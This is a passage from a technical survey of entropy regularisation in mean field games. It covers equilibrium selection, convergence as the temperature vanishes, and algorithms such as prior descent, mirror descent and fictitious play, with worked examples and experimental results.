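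A similar rule does choose between equilibria in potential games, where a single function, the potential, rises or falls with a player's payoff when that player switches strategy. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) studies regularised equilibria that maximise the potential plus a small bonus. The argument above applies with the potential in place of J, so the limit has the largest bonus among the maximisers of the original potential. The choice of bonus function therefore determines which of these equilibria is approached, as the paper notes.

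### A principled choice or an arbitrary one

When a theory predicts several outcomes, players cannot use it to know what to expect from one another. The logit path avoids this problem in almost every finite game because it selects one equilibrium. It also has some empirical support. Zhang reports that when researchers fit the logit model to laboratory experiments, the estimated noise usually falls as participants gain experience, which resembles a slow reduction in temperature.

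But the selected equilibrium depends on the reference policy. If that policy puts 70% on L in the stag hunt, the path starts at p = 0.7, where L pays 2.1 and R pays 2. The path cannot cross 0.7, for the same reason it could not cross 1/2 before, and it ends with everyone on L earning 3. Everyone ends on L if the reference share of L is above 2/3, and on R if it is below. Plain entropy gives the same reversal if the modeller lists L three times, because uniform play then puts 3/4 of the population on L.

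*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2010) gives an example in which no player uses the duplicated action in equilibrium. Two players each earn 180 if they both choose "high" and 90 if they both choose "low". The second player also has a safe option worth 40. If the second player takes it, the first player earns 160 for "low" and nothing for "high". The logit path leads both players to "high", but listing the safe option twice makes it lead them to "low". At high temperatures, the second copy raises the probability of the safe option from a third to a half, which makes "low" more attractive to the first player.

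Hilbe proves that other smooth solution concepts have the same problem. Suppose a formula scores the first player's actions from the table of payoffs, and copying one of the second player's actions never changes the scores. If one of the second player's actions appears three times, slightly changing the first player's payoff in the third copy must give the same scores as making that change in both the second and third copies, because deleting duplicates leaves one original and one changed version either way. If the formula is differentiable, the second copy's payoff therefore has no first-order effect on the scores, and by symmetry neither do the payoffs in the other copies. The scores then cannot depend on the first player's payoffs, so the formula cannot always rank a dominated action below the best one. The theorem does not apply when a reference policy divides an action's weight among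 its copies, but only because the modeller has supplied information that is not in the payoffs.

Deleting exact copies would not be enough either. Zhang proves that in a two-player symmetric game, adding one suitable dominated action can make the path select any strict symmetric equilibrium, meaning one where a player who deviates alone always earns less. In one example, action 1 earns 5 against itself and 2 against action 2, while action 2 earns 1 against action 1 and 4 against itself. The path leads to action 1. Suppose the game also has an action 3, which earns 0, 2 and 6 against actions 1, 2 and 3. Against action 3, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 7. Action 3 is always worse than action 2, but adding it makes action 2 the best response to uniform play. The path then leads to action 2, and each player's reward falls from 5 to 4. Zhang argues that this sensitivity may be realistic,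 citing experiments by Cooper and colleagues in which dominated actions affected which equilibrium people reached.

The equilibrium selected also depends on the form of the bonus. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that the path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two players have different payoffs. If the bonus is the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities instead of entropy, the path leads to the outcome with the larger sum of square-root payoffs. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) extends this rule to any finite number of actions, for games in which players earn nothing unless they coordinate. Suppose one outcome pays the players 9 and 1 and another pays 3.5 to each. The square roots sum to 4 and 3.74, so with the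 logarithmic bonus the path leads to the first outcome. The products of the payoffs are 9 and 12.25, so the second outcome is risk-dominant. Dong and Zhang's proof does not give a comparable rule for entropy.

Other selection rules do not use entropy. One is to take the equilibria of games with N players and let N grow. Another is to add common noise, which is random shocks that affect the whole population at once, and let the size of the shocks shrink to zero. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020) discusses a two-state game that has three equilibria when the horizon is longer than 2. Both rules select the same solution in that game, which gives a single equilibrium unless the population starts evenly split between the states.

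Strong entropy regularisation can select the middle equilibrium, which these methods can rule out. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) gives an example with a lowest, a middle and a highest equilibrium, in which the N-player equilibria do not converge to the middle one. In the coordination game with rewards p and 1−p, entropy regularisation leaves only the middle equilibrium above η = 1/2.

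## Continuous-time games and the limit of vanishing entropy

Entropy distorts the equilibrium least in linear-quadratic games, where actions are real numbers, the state responds linearly to them and costs are quadratic. Players then randomise around the classical action, and the population often moves exactly as it would without entropy. In harder games, researchers use entropy to obtain an equilibrium that they could not obtain directly. They solve the regularised game, let the temperature go to zero, and prove that the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

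### A quadratic cost

Suppose a player chooses a real number u and pays a cost of Ru²/2 + bu, where R > 0 and b may depend on the mean field. The reward is minus this cost, so the classical best response is u = −b/R. With an entropy term, the softmax formula gives a probability density:

p(u) ∝ exp( −(Ru²/2 + bu)/η ) ∝ exp( −R(u + b/R)²/(2η) ).

This is a normal distribution with mean −b/R and variance η/R, so the player takes the classical action on average. Randomising does not change the expected value of bu, but it raises the expected value of Ru²/2 by (R/2)(η/R) = η/2. R cancels because players with a steeper cost randomise less. If the action has m components and R is a matrix, the covariance is ηR⁻¹ and the extra cost is mη/2.

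With finitely many actions, entropy helps repeated best response converge by smoothing a jump in the best response. Here the classical best response is already smooth, and entropy does not change its mean. Suppose the cost is u²/2 − (1 + kū)u, where ū is the population's average action. The best response to ū then has mean 1 + kū at every temperature, so the temperature affects neither the equilibrium average nor whether repeated best response converges to it. If k = 1/2, the equilibrium average is 2 and each round of best responses halves the distance to it. If k = −2, the equilibrium average is 1/3 and each round doubles the distance. If k = 1, there is no equilibrium, because everyone wants to exceed the average by 1.

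### When entropy is negative

The entropy of a density p is −∫ p(u) log p(u) du, which can be negative because a density can exceed one. For the normal distribution above, it equals ½ log(2πeη/R), which for R = 1 is 0.27 at η = 0.1 and −0.88 at η = 0.01. The entropy falls to minus infinity as the policy concentrates on a single action.

The bound of ηT log|A| on exploitability therefore does not carry over. Its proof dropped the entropy of the deviating policy, which was valid only because that entropy could not be negative. A deviation to a single action now has entropy minus infinity, so the proof gives no bound.

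A slightly weaker bound holds in a one-shot game if the actions form a bounded interval, say of length 1, and the reward changes by at most K per unit of action. Compare the softmax policy with a policy that spreads evenly over an interval of width w next to the best action. The second policy loses at most Kw of reward and has entropy log w, while the softmax policy has entropy of at most 0. Since the softmax policy does at least as well on the regularised objective, it loses at most Kw + η log(1/w). Setting w = η/K gives

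Expl(π) ≤ η (1 + log(K/η)) for η ≤ K.

With K = 1, the bound is 0.33 at η = 0.1 and 0.056 at η = 0.01. It still goes to zero, but a little more slowly than the temperature.

### Many players in continuous time

*Exploratory LQG Mean Field Games with Entropy Regularization* (Firoozi and Jaimungal, 2020) solves a general linear-quadratic game with several types of player. Each player's state is subject to random noise and has a drift that is linear in the player's own state and action and in the population's average state and action. Each player's objective penalises large actions and deviations from a target that depends on the average state, and it discounts future penalties at a rate ρ.

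The regularised equilibrium has the same form as in the one-step problem. In each state, a player draws an action from a normal distribution whose mean is the classical equilibrium action and whose covariance is ηR⁻¹. The equations for the mean do not contain η, so a regularised equilibrium exists exactly when a classical one does. Firoozi and Jaimungal also prove that when N players use these policies, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating in the regularised N-player game. The bound has the same form as the classical one of Huang and colleagues.

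The distribution of states is the same as in the classical equilibrium, because only the mean of each player's action distribution enters the dynamics. To see why, suppose a player's state moves at speed u and the player draws a new u every h units of time. Each draw moves the state by a random amount with variance h²η/R. Over a time T, the T/h draws add a total variance of hTη/R, which vanishes as h goes to zero.

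In discrete time the draws do not average out. If the next state is x + u plus noise, each step adds the full variance of the action to the variance of the state. The population's average still follows the classical path, but its members are more spread out.

Firoozi and Jaimungal's theorem also states that the entropy term leaves the distribution of actions unchanged, but this is the distribution of players' mean actions. The actions that players draw vary more, so the entropy term would change the equilibrium if the reward depended on, say, the share of players whose action exceeds some limit.

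Since the mean field is unchanged, we can calculate exploitability exactly. A player who stops randomising saves η/2 per unit of time for each component of the action, and no other deviation does better, so exploitability is mη/(2ρ) for an action with m components. Firoozi and Jaimungal give the cost of exploration as η/(2ρ), which is correct for actions with one component. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, it is 0.5.

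These results are for plain entropy. Firoozi and Jaimungal note that using a reference policy multiplies the normal density by the reference policy's density, which can shift the mean. For example, in the one-step problem with R = 1, a classical action of 1 and a standard normal reference policy, the regularised player chooses 1/(1 + η) on average, or 0.91 at η = 0.1.

### When randomising changes the population

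In some systems, larger actions make the outcome noisier. A trader who takes a larger position, for example, faces larger swings in wealth. *Entropy Regularization for Mean Field Games with Learning* (Guo, Xu and Zariphopoulou, 2020) solves a finite-horizon game of this kind. When a player in state X takes action u, the state drifts at rate A(m − X) + Bu, where m is the population's average state, and the random shocks to X have size D|u|. The player loses Q(X − m)²/2 per unit of time and Q̄(X − m)²/2 at the end. The action does not directly add to the loss, but the noise it creates tends to push the player away from the average.

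At time s, the equilibrium policy is normal with

mean B(m − x)/D² and variance η/(D²cₛ),

where cₛ = Q/k + (Q̄ − Q/k) exp(−k(T−s)) and k = 2A + B²/D².

The number cₛ measures how heavily a player is penalised for being away from the average at time s. As the end approaches, players randomise less if the final penalty is large (Q̄ > Q/k), because cₛ rises over time, and more if the penalty is small (Q̄ < Q/k). With the parameters from Guo and colleagues' experiment (A = 2, B = 3, D = 2, Q = 3, Q̄ = 2, T = 0.1), the variance of the action at η = 1 falls from 0.193 at the start to 0.125 at the end.

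The mean of the policy is again the classical action, and the population's average stays constant over time, as it does without entropy. The spread of the population does change. The size of the shocks depends on the mean squared action, so the random part of the action adds noise that does not average out, however often players draw new actions. The population's variance v follows

dv/ds = −kv + η/cₛ.

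With the same parameters and an initial variance of 0.99, the final variance is 0.53 in the classical equilibrium, 0.58 at η = 1 and 0.67 at η = 3. The regularised model therefore predicts the average correctly but overestimates how many players end up far from it. Exploitability is ηT/2, or just 0.05 at η = 1, because rewards in this game depend on the population only through its average.

Guo and colleagues ran a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy in the direction that appears to improve its reward. The algorithm failed to converge without entropy, but converged in five rounds at η = 1 and in three at η = 3. Entropy must have helped the learning process itself, because the mean of the best response does not depend on η, so a smoother equilibrium map cannot explain the difference.

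### A bonus for being different

Guo and colleagues also study an "enhanced" entropy, which adds a second bonus, with weight η′, for actions that are rare among the other players. The bonus for action u is minus the logarithm of the density that other players' policies give to u, averaged over the population.

The second bonus changes the mean of the policy as well as its variance. The mean becomes

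(1 + η′/η) B(m − x)/D²,

so with equal weights, players correct their distance from the average twice as strongly as in the classical equilibrium. This does not disappear at low temperatures. If η and η′ go to zero together in a fixed ratio, the factor 1 + η′/η stays the same and the limit is not a classical equilibrium. As the weights shrink, the other players' actions become more concentrated, so the logarithm of their density becomes steeper at the same rate. To recover the classical policy, η′ must shrink faster than η.

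### Using entropy to prove that an equilibrium exists

Linear-quadratic games have explicit solutions, but for many other games it is hard to prove even that an equilibrium exists. Adding an entropy term gives a way to prove existence in four steps.

1. Solve the regularised game at each positive temperature. The regularised best response is unique and varies continuously with the mean field, so a fixed-point theorem usually applies.
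2. Show that these solutions all stay in one compact set, meaning a set in which every sequence has a convergent subsequence. This requires bounds on the values and mean fields that hold however small η is.
3. Take a sequence of temperatures that tends to zero, and select a subsequence along which the policies, values and mean fields converge.
4. Identify the limit. The limiting policy must use only actions that are optimal against the limiting mean field, and it must produce that mean field.

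For finite games, the last two steps took only a few lines in the proof of the limit theorem in the previous section. With continuous actions, the second step needs care because entropy can fall to minus infinity. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping* that the size of the entropy grows no faster than |log η| as η tends to zero, so the entropy term in the objective is at most of order η|log η|, which tends to zero. They assume that the action set has no infinitely sharp corners, so that there is always room to randomise near the best action.

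### Why the limit may be a relaxed equilibrium

In the crowding game where L is better than R by 2 − 3p, no deterministic policy is an equilibrium when everybody follows it. As the temperature falls to zero, the regularised share on L tends to 2/3. In the limit, each player chooses L with probability 2/3, both options are equally good, and the entropy term no longer rewards randomising. This is a relaxed equilibrium, meaning a classical equilibrium in which players may randomise between equally good actions.

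The fourth step of the method cannot rule this out. It shows that actions worse than the best by a fixed amount have probability zero in the limit, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the best actions. If every state has only one best action, the limiting policy is deterministic.

### Games where direct proofs run into trouble

Yu and colleagues study a discrete-time game between one major player, who is large enough to affect everyone, and a population of minor players who each choose when to stop. The usual fixed-point theorem requires the set of possible responses to a mean field to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two responses. The set may not be convex when two or more actions are equally good for the major player.

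In one of their examples, the major player earns 1 by stopping at time 1 or at time 2. A minor player earns 1/2 by stopping at time 0 and 1/3 by stopping at time 2. A minor player who stops at time 1 earns 1 if the major player also stops then, and nothing otherwise. Minor players see the major player's move before making their own. They should stop at time 1 if the major player is certain to stop then, and at time 0 if the major player is certain to stop at time 2.

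A mixture of these two responses, in which half of the minor players stop at time 0 and half at time 1 whatever happens, is not optimal against any strategy of the major player. If the major player might continue past time 1, then in that event the minor players who stop at time 1 get nothing, when they could get 1/3 by waiting. If the major player is certain to stop at time 1, those who stop at time 0 get 1/2 instead of 1.

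Yu and colleagues add entropy only to the major player's objective. The major player then has a single best strategy, which varies continuously with the mean field. For a fixed strategy of the major player, the minor players' responses form a convex set, so ties between those responses cause no difficulty.

*Changing preferences.* Suppose a person gives full weight to rewards received now and half weight to all later ones. Offered 10 in a month or 15 in two months, they prefer the 15, which they value at 7.5, to the 10, which they value at 5. A month later, they prefer the 10, which now has full weight, to the 15, which they still value at 7.5. *Equilibrium for Time-inconsistent Mean Field Games* treats such a player as a sequence of selves. In equilibrium, no self can gain by briefly departing from the policy that later selves will follow. Standard existence proofs for mean field games rely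 on the player optimising one objective over a compact set of randomised behaviours, but here each self has its own objective.

The limit is also harder to identify in this continuous-time game. As the temperature falls, a policy may switch between actions faster and faster. It then converges only on average, just as the average of sin(nt) over any fixed interval tends to zero as n grows. When two sequences converge only on average, their product may not converge to the product of their limits. For example, sin(nt) averages to zero, but its square averages to 1/2. The population's movement depends on the product of the policy's drift and the density of players, so the proof would fail if both converged only on average. The paper avoids this by proving that the density converges in a stronger sense.

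*Switching between effort levels.* In *Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching*, Liang, Wang and Yu (2026) study a race to finish a project, such as a patent race. Players choose among finitely many effort levels and incur a fixed cost each time they switch. Higher effort makes them likely to finish sooner. The prize depends on the share of players who have already finished. As in the crowding game, an equilibrium in deterministic strategies may not exist.

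In the regularised version, players choose the rates at which they randomly switch levels, so the problem becomes a mean field game with finitely many states. If prizes are convex, meaning that they fall most steeply among the earliest finishers, the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition holds. The regularised equilibrium is then unique, and an algorithm in which players respond to the average of past behaviour converges to it.

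*Optimal stopping.* *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* proves that an equilibrium with randomised stopping exists at every temperature, including zero. The entropy term is therefore not needed for existence; it is there to support learning algorithms, and its form is unusual. Let ξₜ be the probability that a player has stopped by time t, given what has happened so far. The player receives a bonus of η times the integral of ℰ(ξₜ) over time, where ℰ is a concave function such as ℰ(z) = −z log z. This function is largest at z = 1/e, so the bonus accumulates fastest when the probability of having already stopped is about 37%.

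This bonus leads to different behaviour from a softmax choice at each moment. Suppose staying gives a reward of r per unit of time and stopping gives zero. If r is greater than −η, the player stops at once with probability exp(−1 − r/η) and otherwise stays until the end. For r = 0 this probability is 37%. If r is −η or less, the player is certain to stop at once, whereas a softmax policy would always leave some chance of staying.

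### What converges, and how fast

The four papers prove different kinds of convergence as η goes to zero.

| Paper | Entropy applies to | Setting and main assumptions | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The major player's actions | Discrete time; finitely many states for the major player; continuous rewards and transitions | A subsequence, to a relaxed equilibrium |
| *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* | The probability of having stopped | Continuous time; continuous rewards; the population affects rewards but not how states move | A subsequence in general; the whole family if rewards are monotone and the classical best response is always unique |
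| *Equilibrium for Time-inconsistent Mean Field Games* | Every player's actions | Continuous time; finite horizon; general discounting | A subsequence, to a relaxed equilibrium |
| Liang and colleagues | Rates of switching | Continuous time; positive effort levels; prizes that fall with rank | A subsequence, to a relaxed equilibrium; the whole family of finishing-time distributions if prizes are strictly convex |

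If every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges to an equilibrium, and the equilibrium is unique, then the whole family converges to it. In the switching game, strictly convex prizes guarantee a unique distribution of finishing times but not unique switching policies, so the policies might still not converge. In the stopping game, assuming a unique classical best response also rules out ties, so the limit is an equilibrium with ordinary, non-random stopping times.

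None of these arguments gives a rate of convergence. They rely on compactness, which guarantees that a limit exists but does not bound the distance between the regularised equilibrium and that limit at a given temperature.

In some cases, the argument used for finite games still bounds exploitability. The bonus −z log z in the stopping game lies between 0 and 1/e, so exploitability is at most ηT/e, or 0.037 for η = 0.1 and T = 1. In the major-minor game with two actions, the major player can gain at most ηT log 2 by deviating, and the minor players can gain nothing because their objective has no entropy term.

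These bounds do not control the mean field, which can converge very slowly even when the equilibrium is unique and the whole family converges. Consider two one-shot games in which a share p of players choose L. In one, L is better than R by 2/3 − p, and in the other by (2/3 − p)³. Both games satisfy the strict monotonicity condition and have a single classical equilibrium at p = 2/3. At temperature η = 0.01, the regularised share is 0.660 in the first game but only 0.545 in the second. Lowering η to 0.0001 practically removes the error in the first game, but the share in the second is still 0.629. A convergence theorem therefore guarantees that a low enough temperature would give an accurate answer, but not that the temperature used in a given computation was low enough.

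## Experiments with temperature and ways to reduce the bias

Convergence proofs require a high temperature, but the bounds guarantee a small bias only when the temperature is low. Both results describe the worst case, so only experiments can show whether a given game has a temperature at which the algorithm converges and the bias is acceptably small. Cui and Koeppl ran such experiments on four problems in 2021. Researchers have since mostly looked for ways to remove the bias while keeping the stability that entropy provides.

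### Four test problems

The simplest problem is the crowding game in which, when a share p of players goes left, going left is better than going right by 2 − 3p. In the classical equilibrium, which has no entropy term, 2/3 of players go left.

The next game is a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. If shares x, y and z of the population play rock, paper and scissors, the rewards are 2z − y for rock, 4x − 2z for paper and 6y − 3x for scissors. All three are equal when 34% play rock, 26% paper and 40% scissors. Repeated best response never reaches this equilibrium. If everyone starts with scissors, the whole population switches to rock, then paper, then back to scissors, and exploitability cycles through 2, 4 and 6.

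The third problem is the epidemic game, which lasts fifty steps and starts with 60% of players infected. Infection costs a player 1 per step, and distancing costs 0.5. Infected players recover with probability 0.3 per step, and a susceptible player who goes out catches the infection with probability 0.81 times the infected share. We can calculate from these numbers that, during the long middle stretch of the classical equilibrium, about 37% of the population is infected and about 41% of susceptible players distance. At that infection level, susceptible players are indifferent between going out and distancing, and that much distancing keeps the level constant. A player's total cost over the game is roughly 25, which gives a scale for the results below.

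In the last problem, taxis start on a tile between two small regions and cannot return to it, so each driver commits to one region. Picking up or delivering a passenger earns 1 in the first region and 1.2 in the second. If a share m of the taxis is on a tile, each one there gets stuck in a jam and fails to move with probability 10m, up to a maximum of 0.7. The game lasts 100 steps and has about 2²⁷ states, too many for exact calculation, so Cui and Koeppl estimated action values with a neural network and simulated the population.

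### Results at different temperatures

In the crowding game, Cui and Koeppl state that η > 1 guarantees convergence. Their formula gives a bound of 1 if the distance between mean fields is the sum of absolute differences, and 2 if it is half that sum. They saw convergence from about η = 0.7, which agrees with the exact threshold of about 0.73. At the threshold, exploitability is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for uniform randomisation.

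Lower temperatures have better equilibria, but repeated best response does not reach them. At η = 0.5, the regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of 0.08, but the iteration ends up alternating between 15% and 96% of players on the left, with an average exploitability of about 1.08 over the cycle. Lowering the temperature from 0.73 to 0.5 to improve accuracy would therefore make the result ten times worse.

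Entropy helps less in rock-paper-scissors. Linearising the regularised map at its fixed point gives a threshold temperature of about η = 1.67. At that temperature, exploitability is 0.26, not much below the uniform policy's 0.33.

In the epidemic, convergence took longer as the temperature fell, until the iteration entered a cycle. The lowest average exploitability with a uniform reference policy was about 0.281, or around 1% of what a player loses in the game. Cui and Koeppl observed that an iteration that fails to converge sometimes passes through policies with lower exploitability than any convergent run reaches. Stopping at one of these policies requires measuring exploitability accurately at every round. Exact calculation makes this possible in small games, but neural-network estimates may not be accurate enough.

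The method failed on the taxi problem. The policy swung between the two regions, as in the crowding game, and no temperature made it both converge and perform well. The uniform reference policy has an exploitability of about 35, because most states require one particular action and a driver who moves at random seldom delivers a passenger. A temperature high enough to stop the swings therefore pulls drivers towards a very bad policy. The test was also short, with five runs of 15 rounds each, because every round required training a network from scratch.

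### Prior descent

A better reference policy would reduce the bias without a lower temperature, and the regularised equilibrium is itself a candidate. Cui and Koeppl call the resulting algorithm prior descent:

1. Start with the uniform policy as the reference policy q, and choose a temperature η at which the iteration converges.
2. Find the regularised equilibrium for q by repeated best response.
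3. Make the equilibrium policy the new q, and return to step 2.

In the crowding game at η = 1, step 2 always converges, because the slope of the map is at most 0.75 for any reference policy. With the uniform reference policy, the share on the left would stay at 0.571. Updating the reference policy removes the remaining error:

| Round | Share going left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform policy) | 0.500 | 0.250 |
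| 1 | 0.571 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.001 |

Each round adds (2 − 3p)/η to the log-odds of going left, where p is the new share, so the process can stop only when the two sides are equally good. More generally, if prior descent converges, its limit is a classical equilibrium. Suppose some action a were better in the limit than an action b that players still used. Each round would then multiply the odds of a against b by a factor that stays above one, so the odds would grow without bound and b would disappear.

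This argument assumes convergence. For one-shot games with monotone rewards, a short calculation goes further. Let π* be a classical equilibrium, πₖ the policy after round k, and D(π, π′) the relative entropy of π with respect to π′. In a one-shot game the mean field is the policy itself, so the softmax formula gives πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a) exp(r(a, πₖ₊₁)/η). Taking logarithms and averaging over π* and πₖ₊₁ leads to

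D(π*, πₖ₊₁) = D(π*, πₖ) − D(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) − (1/η) Σₐ (π*(a) − πₖ₊₁(a)) r(a, πₖ₊₁).

By monotonicity, the last sum is at least as large as the same sum with r(a, π*) in place of r(a, πₖ₊₁). That second sum is nonnegative because π* is a best response to itself. The divergence from equilibrium therefore falls by at least D(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) in every round. If the first policy is uniform, the total fall cannot exceed log|A|, so D(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) must tend to zero.

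Isobe and colleagues prove that the same update converges in games with several periods if rewards are monotone and transitions do not depend on the population. They note that standard theory for such methods does not directly give this result, because the mean field changes with the policy.

The theorem covers the crowding game but not the other problems. In the epidemic, the transitions depend on the population through infection. Rock-paper-scissors has fixed transitions, but its rewards are not monotone. Moving players from scissors to rock lowers the reward for rock by 2 per unit moved and the reward for scissors by 3, so rock becomes relatively more attractive as more people play it. Prior descent still found the exact equilibrium of this game in Cui and Koeppl's experiments. A local calculation suggests that this is because one full round at η = 2 multiplies the distance to the equilibrium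 by about 0.72 when that distance is small.

In the epidemic, prior descent reached an exploitability of about 0.068, a quarter of the lowest value obtained with a uniform reference policy. With a fixed temperature, exploitability did not fall steadily, and the process had not converged after at least 1,000 rounds. To get the better result, Cui and Koeppl raised the temperature by a constant factor after each round. A high temperature keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, so once the reference policy is good, a bad round can do less damage.

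No theorem guarantees that prior descent lowers exploitability in every round, and in the stag hunt the first round can raise it. Hunting in the group has a payoff of 3p if a share p of players joins, and hunting alone has a payoff of 2. The uniform policy has an exploitability of 0.25. After one round of prior descent at η = 1, the share in the group is 0.196 and exploitability is 0.28. Exploitability falls towards zero in later rounds, but the policy approaches the equilibrium where everyone hunts alone and gets 2, not the one where everyone hunts in the group and gets 3.

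Prior descent also requires a lot of computation. Cui and Koeppl used up to 50 reference policies, with 100 best-response calculations for each, but this was too much computation for the taxi problem. They did not give an automatic rule for choosing the temperature in each round, leaving that for future work.

### A later test with costly information

Becherer and colleagues tested the same approach in 2026 on an epidemic in which players do not know whether they are infected. A free test gives the result after three days, and a paid one the next day. Only infected people who go out spread the infection, and going out while infected carries a higher penalty than staying in.

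Their uniqueness theorem requires a very high temperature. One condition is that η exceeds 2M/((1−γ) log(1/γ)), where M bounds the reward and γ is the discount factor. For M = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, that is about 285. Much of this bound comes from an avoidable exponential factor like the one in Cui and Koeppl's proof.

The experiments used temperatures around a thousand times lower. With a uniform reference policy, lower temperatures gave lower exploitability but needed more rounds, and the computation diverged below η = 0.2. Prior descent did far better than any run with a uniform reference policy and also generally converged at small η. Raising the temperature between rounds, which had helped Cui and Koeppl, made no significant difference here.

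Becherer and colleagues had no formula for a workable temperature in this game. They found one by trying a range of values, and they warn that such a search requires a lot of computation.

### Lowering the temperature during learning

Annealing, another way to reduce the bias, starts at a high temperature and lowers it during the computation. It does not make repeated best response stable. In the crowding game, repeated best response still fails below η = 0.73, even if the temperature fell slowly and the population had been almost exactly at equilibrium. The algorithm must also take smaller steps, so annealing needs coordinated schedules for the temperature and the step size. Prior descent avoids this problem because it removes the bias without changing the temperature, and therefore without changing the steepness of the map.

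Theory offers limited help in choosing the schedules. *Bregman-projected mirror methods for regularized stationary mean-field games* (2026) proves that its iteration converges to the unique regularised solution at each fixed level of regularisation, and that subsequences of these solutions converge to solutions of the original game as the level goes to zero. These results justify solving the game to high accuracy at one level before moving to the next. They do not determine how many steps each level needs because, as the paper points out, the convergence is not uniform in the level of regularisation.

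Xie and colleagues give an explicit rate at a fixed temperature. Their algorithm updates the policy and the mean field together, taking a small step in each, and the average over K rounds approaches the regularised equilibrium with an error of order

K^(−1/5) / √η,

up to logarithms and errors in estimating action values. Halving this error takes 32 times as many rounds. A lower temperature slows convergence but reduces the bias, which is at most proportional to η. If we treat the two errors as comparable and choose η to balance them, η should shrink like K^(−2/15), and so does the total error. Halving the total then takes about 180 times as many rounds.

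Even this slow rate may not be achievable, because the theorem assumes that the regularised equilibrium map is a contraction, and in many games it stops being one before the temperature gets close to zero.

### Penalising only the change between policies

Prior descent solves a complete regularised game before each update of the reference policy. Online mirror descent updates it after every step. With step size α, one update is

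πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a)^(1−αη) exp(αQₖ(a)),

where Qₖ(a) is the value of action a against the current mean field. Xie and colleagues use this form with a positive η. The exponent 1−αη gradually discounts the past, and setting πₖ₊₁ = πₖ shows that the update comes to rest at the softmax policy with temperature η. With η = 0 the exponent is one and the bias disappears, because the only penalty left is for changing the policy.

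In the crowding game with step size α = 1 and η = 0, mirror descent moves the share on the left from 0.5 to 0.622, 0.653, 0.662 and 0.665 in four steps. This is faster than prior descent at η = 1, and each step needs only one evaluation of the rewards. But mirror descent converges near the equilibrium of this game only if α is below 3. In the rock-paper-scissors game the limit on α is about 0.2, because larger steps make the population spiral outwards. An exact round of prior descent is stable near both equilibria at every temperature, since it uses the rewards of the new population rather than the old one. However, repeated best response cannot carry out that exact round at low temperatures.

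*Regularization of the policy updates for stabilizing Mean Field Games* (Algumaei, Solozabal and colleagues, 2023) limits policy changes in another way, by adapting proximal policy optimisation to mean field games. The algorithm calculates the ratio of each sampled action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the current mean field. Once this ratio has moved beyond a set range in the direction that increases the objective, moving it further brings no additional increase. A second limit of the same kind applies to updates made while the mean field is fixed. Both limits apply only to changes in the policy, so they do not favour randomness in the final policy.

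They compared this algorithm with neural-network versions of mirror descent and fictitious play on two grids where players head for a target and avoid crowds. The figures are exploitabilities averaged over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Algorithm | Four rooms, 40 steps | Maze, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field proximal policy optimisation | 15.8 ± 2.0 | 93.6 ± 38.1 |
| Mirror descent | 64.4 ± 24.8 | 153.8 ± 93.1 |
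| Fictitious play | 127.4 ± 15.2 | 929.5 ± 46.4 |

This method clearly outperforms mirror descent in the first task. In the maze, the two ranges overlap, and five runs are too few to tell which method is better. The evidence for this method is experimental, and its limits on policy changes do not by themselves guarantee an equilibrium.

### Fictitious play with and without entropy

Fictitious play damps the swings by averaging each round's best response with those from all previous rounds, so the response in round k moves the average by only about 1/k. An average of deterministic policies can be a mixed policy, so even without an entropy term the method can find equilibria that require randomisation.

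The results depend on whether the algorithm averages the mean fields, the policies, or both. If it averages only the mean fields, the policy in each round is still a deterministic best response. In the crowding game, the averaged mean field can approach 2/3 while every policy sends the whole population to one side. Cui and Koeppl found that this version failed without entropy but converged in the crowding game and the epidemic once they added any amount of it. Averaging only the policies appeared to reach the exact equilibrium in the crowding game and in rock-paper-scissors. Averaging both reached it only in the crowding game, and adding entropy gave better results in rock-paper-scissors and the epidemic.

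No version found the classical equilibrium of the epidemic, and prior descent achieved a lower exploitability there than any of them. Averaging is also awkward with neural networks because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies, so an exact average requires storing every past policy. Results about the final policy are therefore more useful in large problems than results about an average. *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) proves that the final policy converges in games where players interact more strongly with some parts of the population than with others, but its objective keeps the entropy term, so the bias remains.

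### Algorithms for the original game

Some methods leave the reward unchanged and rely on the structure of the game. Yardim and colleagues, in their study of tractability, list results for fictitious play and online mirror descent under monotone rewards and population-independent transitions. In idealised continuous-time versions, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t. They also mention an approach that turns the equilibrium conditions into an optimisation problem. It doesn't need monotonicity, but its guarantee holds only if the computation starts close enough to a solution. Becherer and colleagues point out that such a formulation can be used to search for several equilibria.

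For long-run average rewards, Akbaş and colleagues describe an algorithm by Zeng and co-authors that learns from one continuous run of the game. It updates its estimates of the action values, the policy and the population together, without solving a decision problem in each round. Its guarantee covers a finite number of steps and applies to the unregularised game. The guarantee assumes a structural condition that permits several equilibria, so it does not rest on contraction alone. Another method, by Ocello and co-authors, keeps the entropy term and approximates the average-reward problem by a discounted one, which adds a second source of error.

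| Method | What it converges to | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated softmax best response | Regularised equilibrium | Temperature above the contraction threshold |
| Averaged updates of Xie and colleagues | Regularised equilibrium | Regularised map is a contraction; conditions on which states players visit |
| Fictitious play or mirror descent without entropy | Classical equilibrium | Monotone rewards; population-independent transitions; continuous time |
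| Proximal method of Isobe and colleagues | Set of classical equilibria | Monotone rewards; population-independent transitions |
| Algorithm of Zeng and co-authors | Classical equilibrium with average rewards | Structural condition that allows several equilibria |

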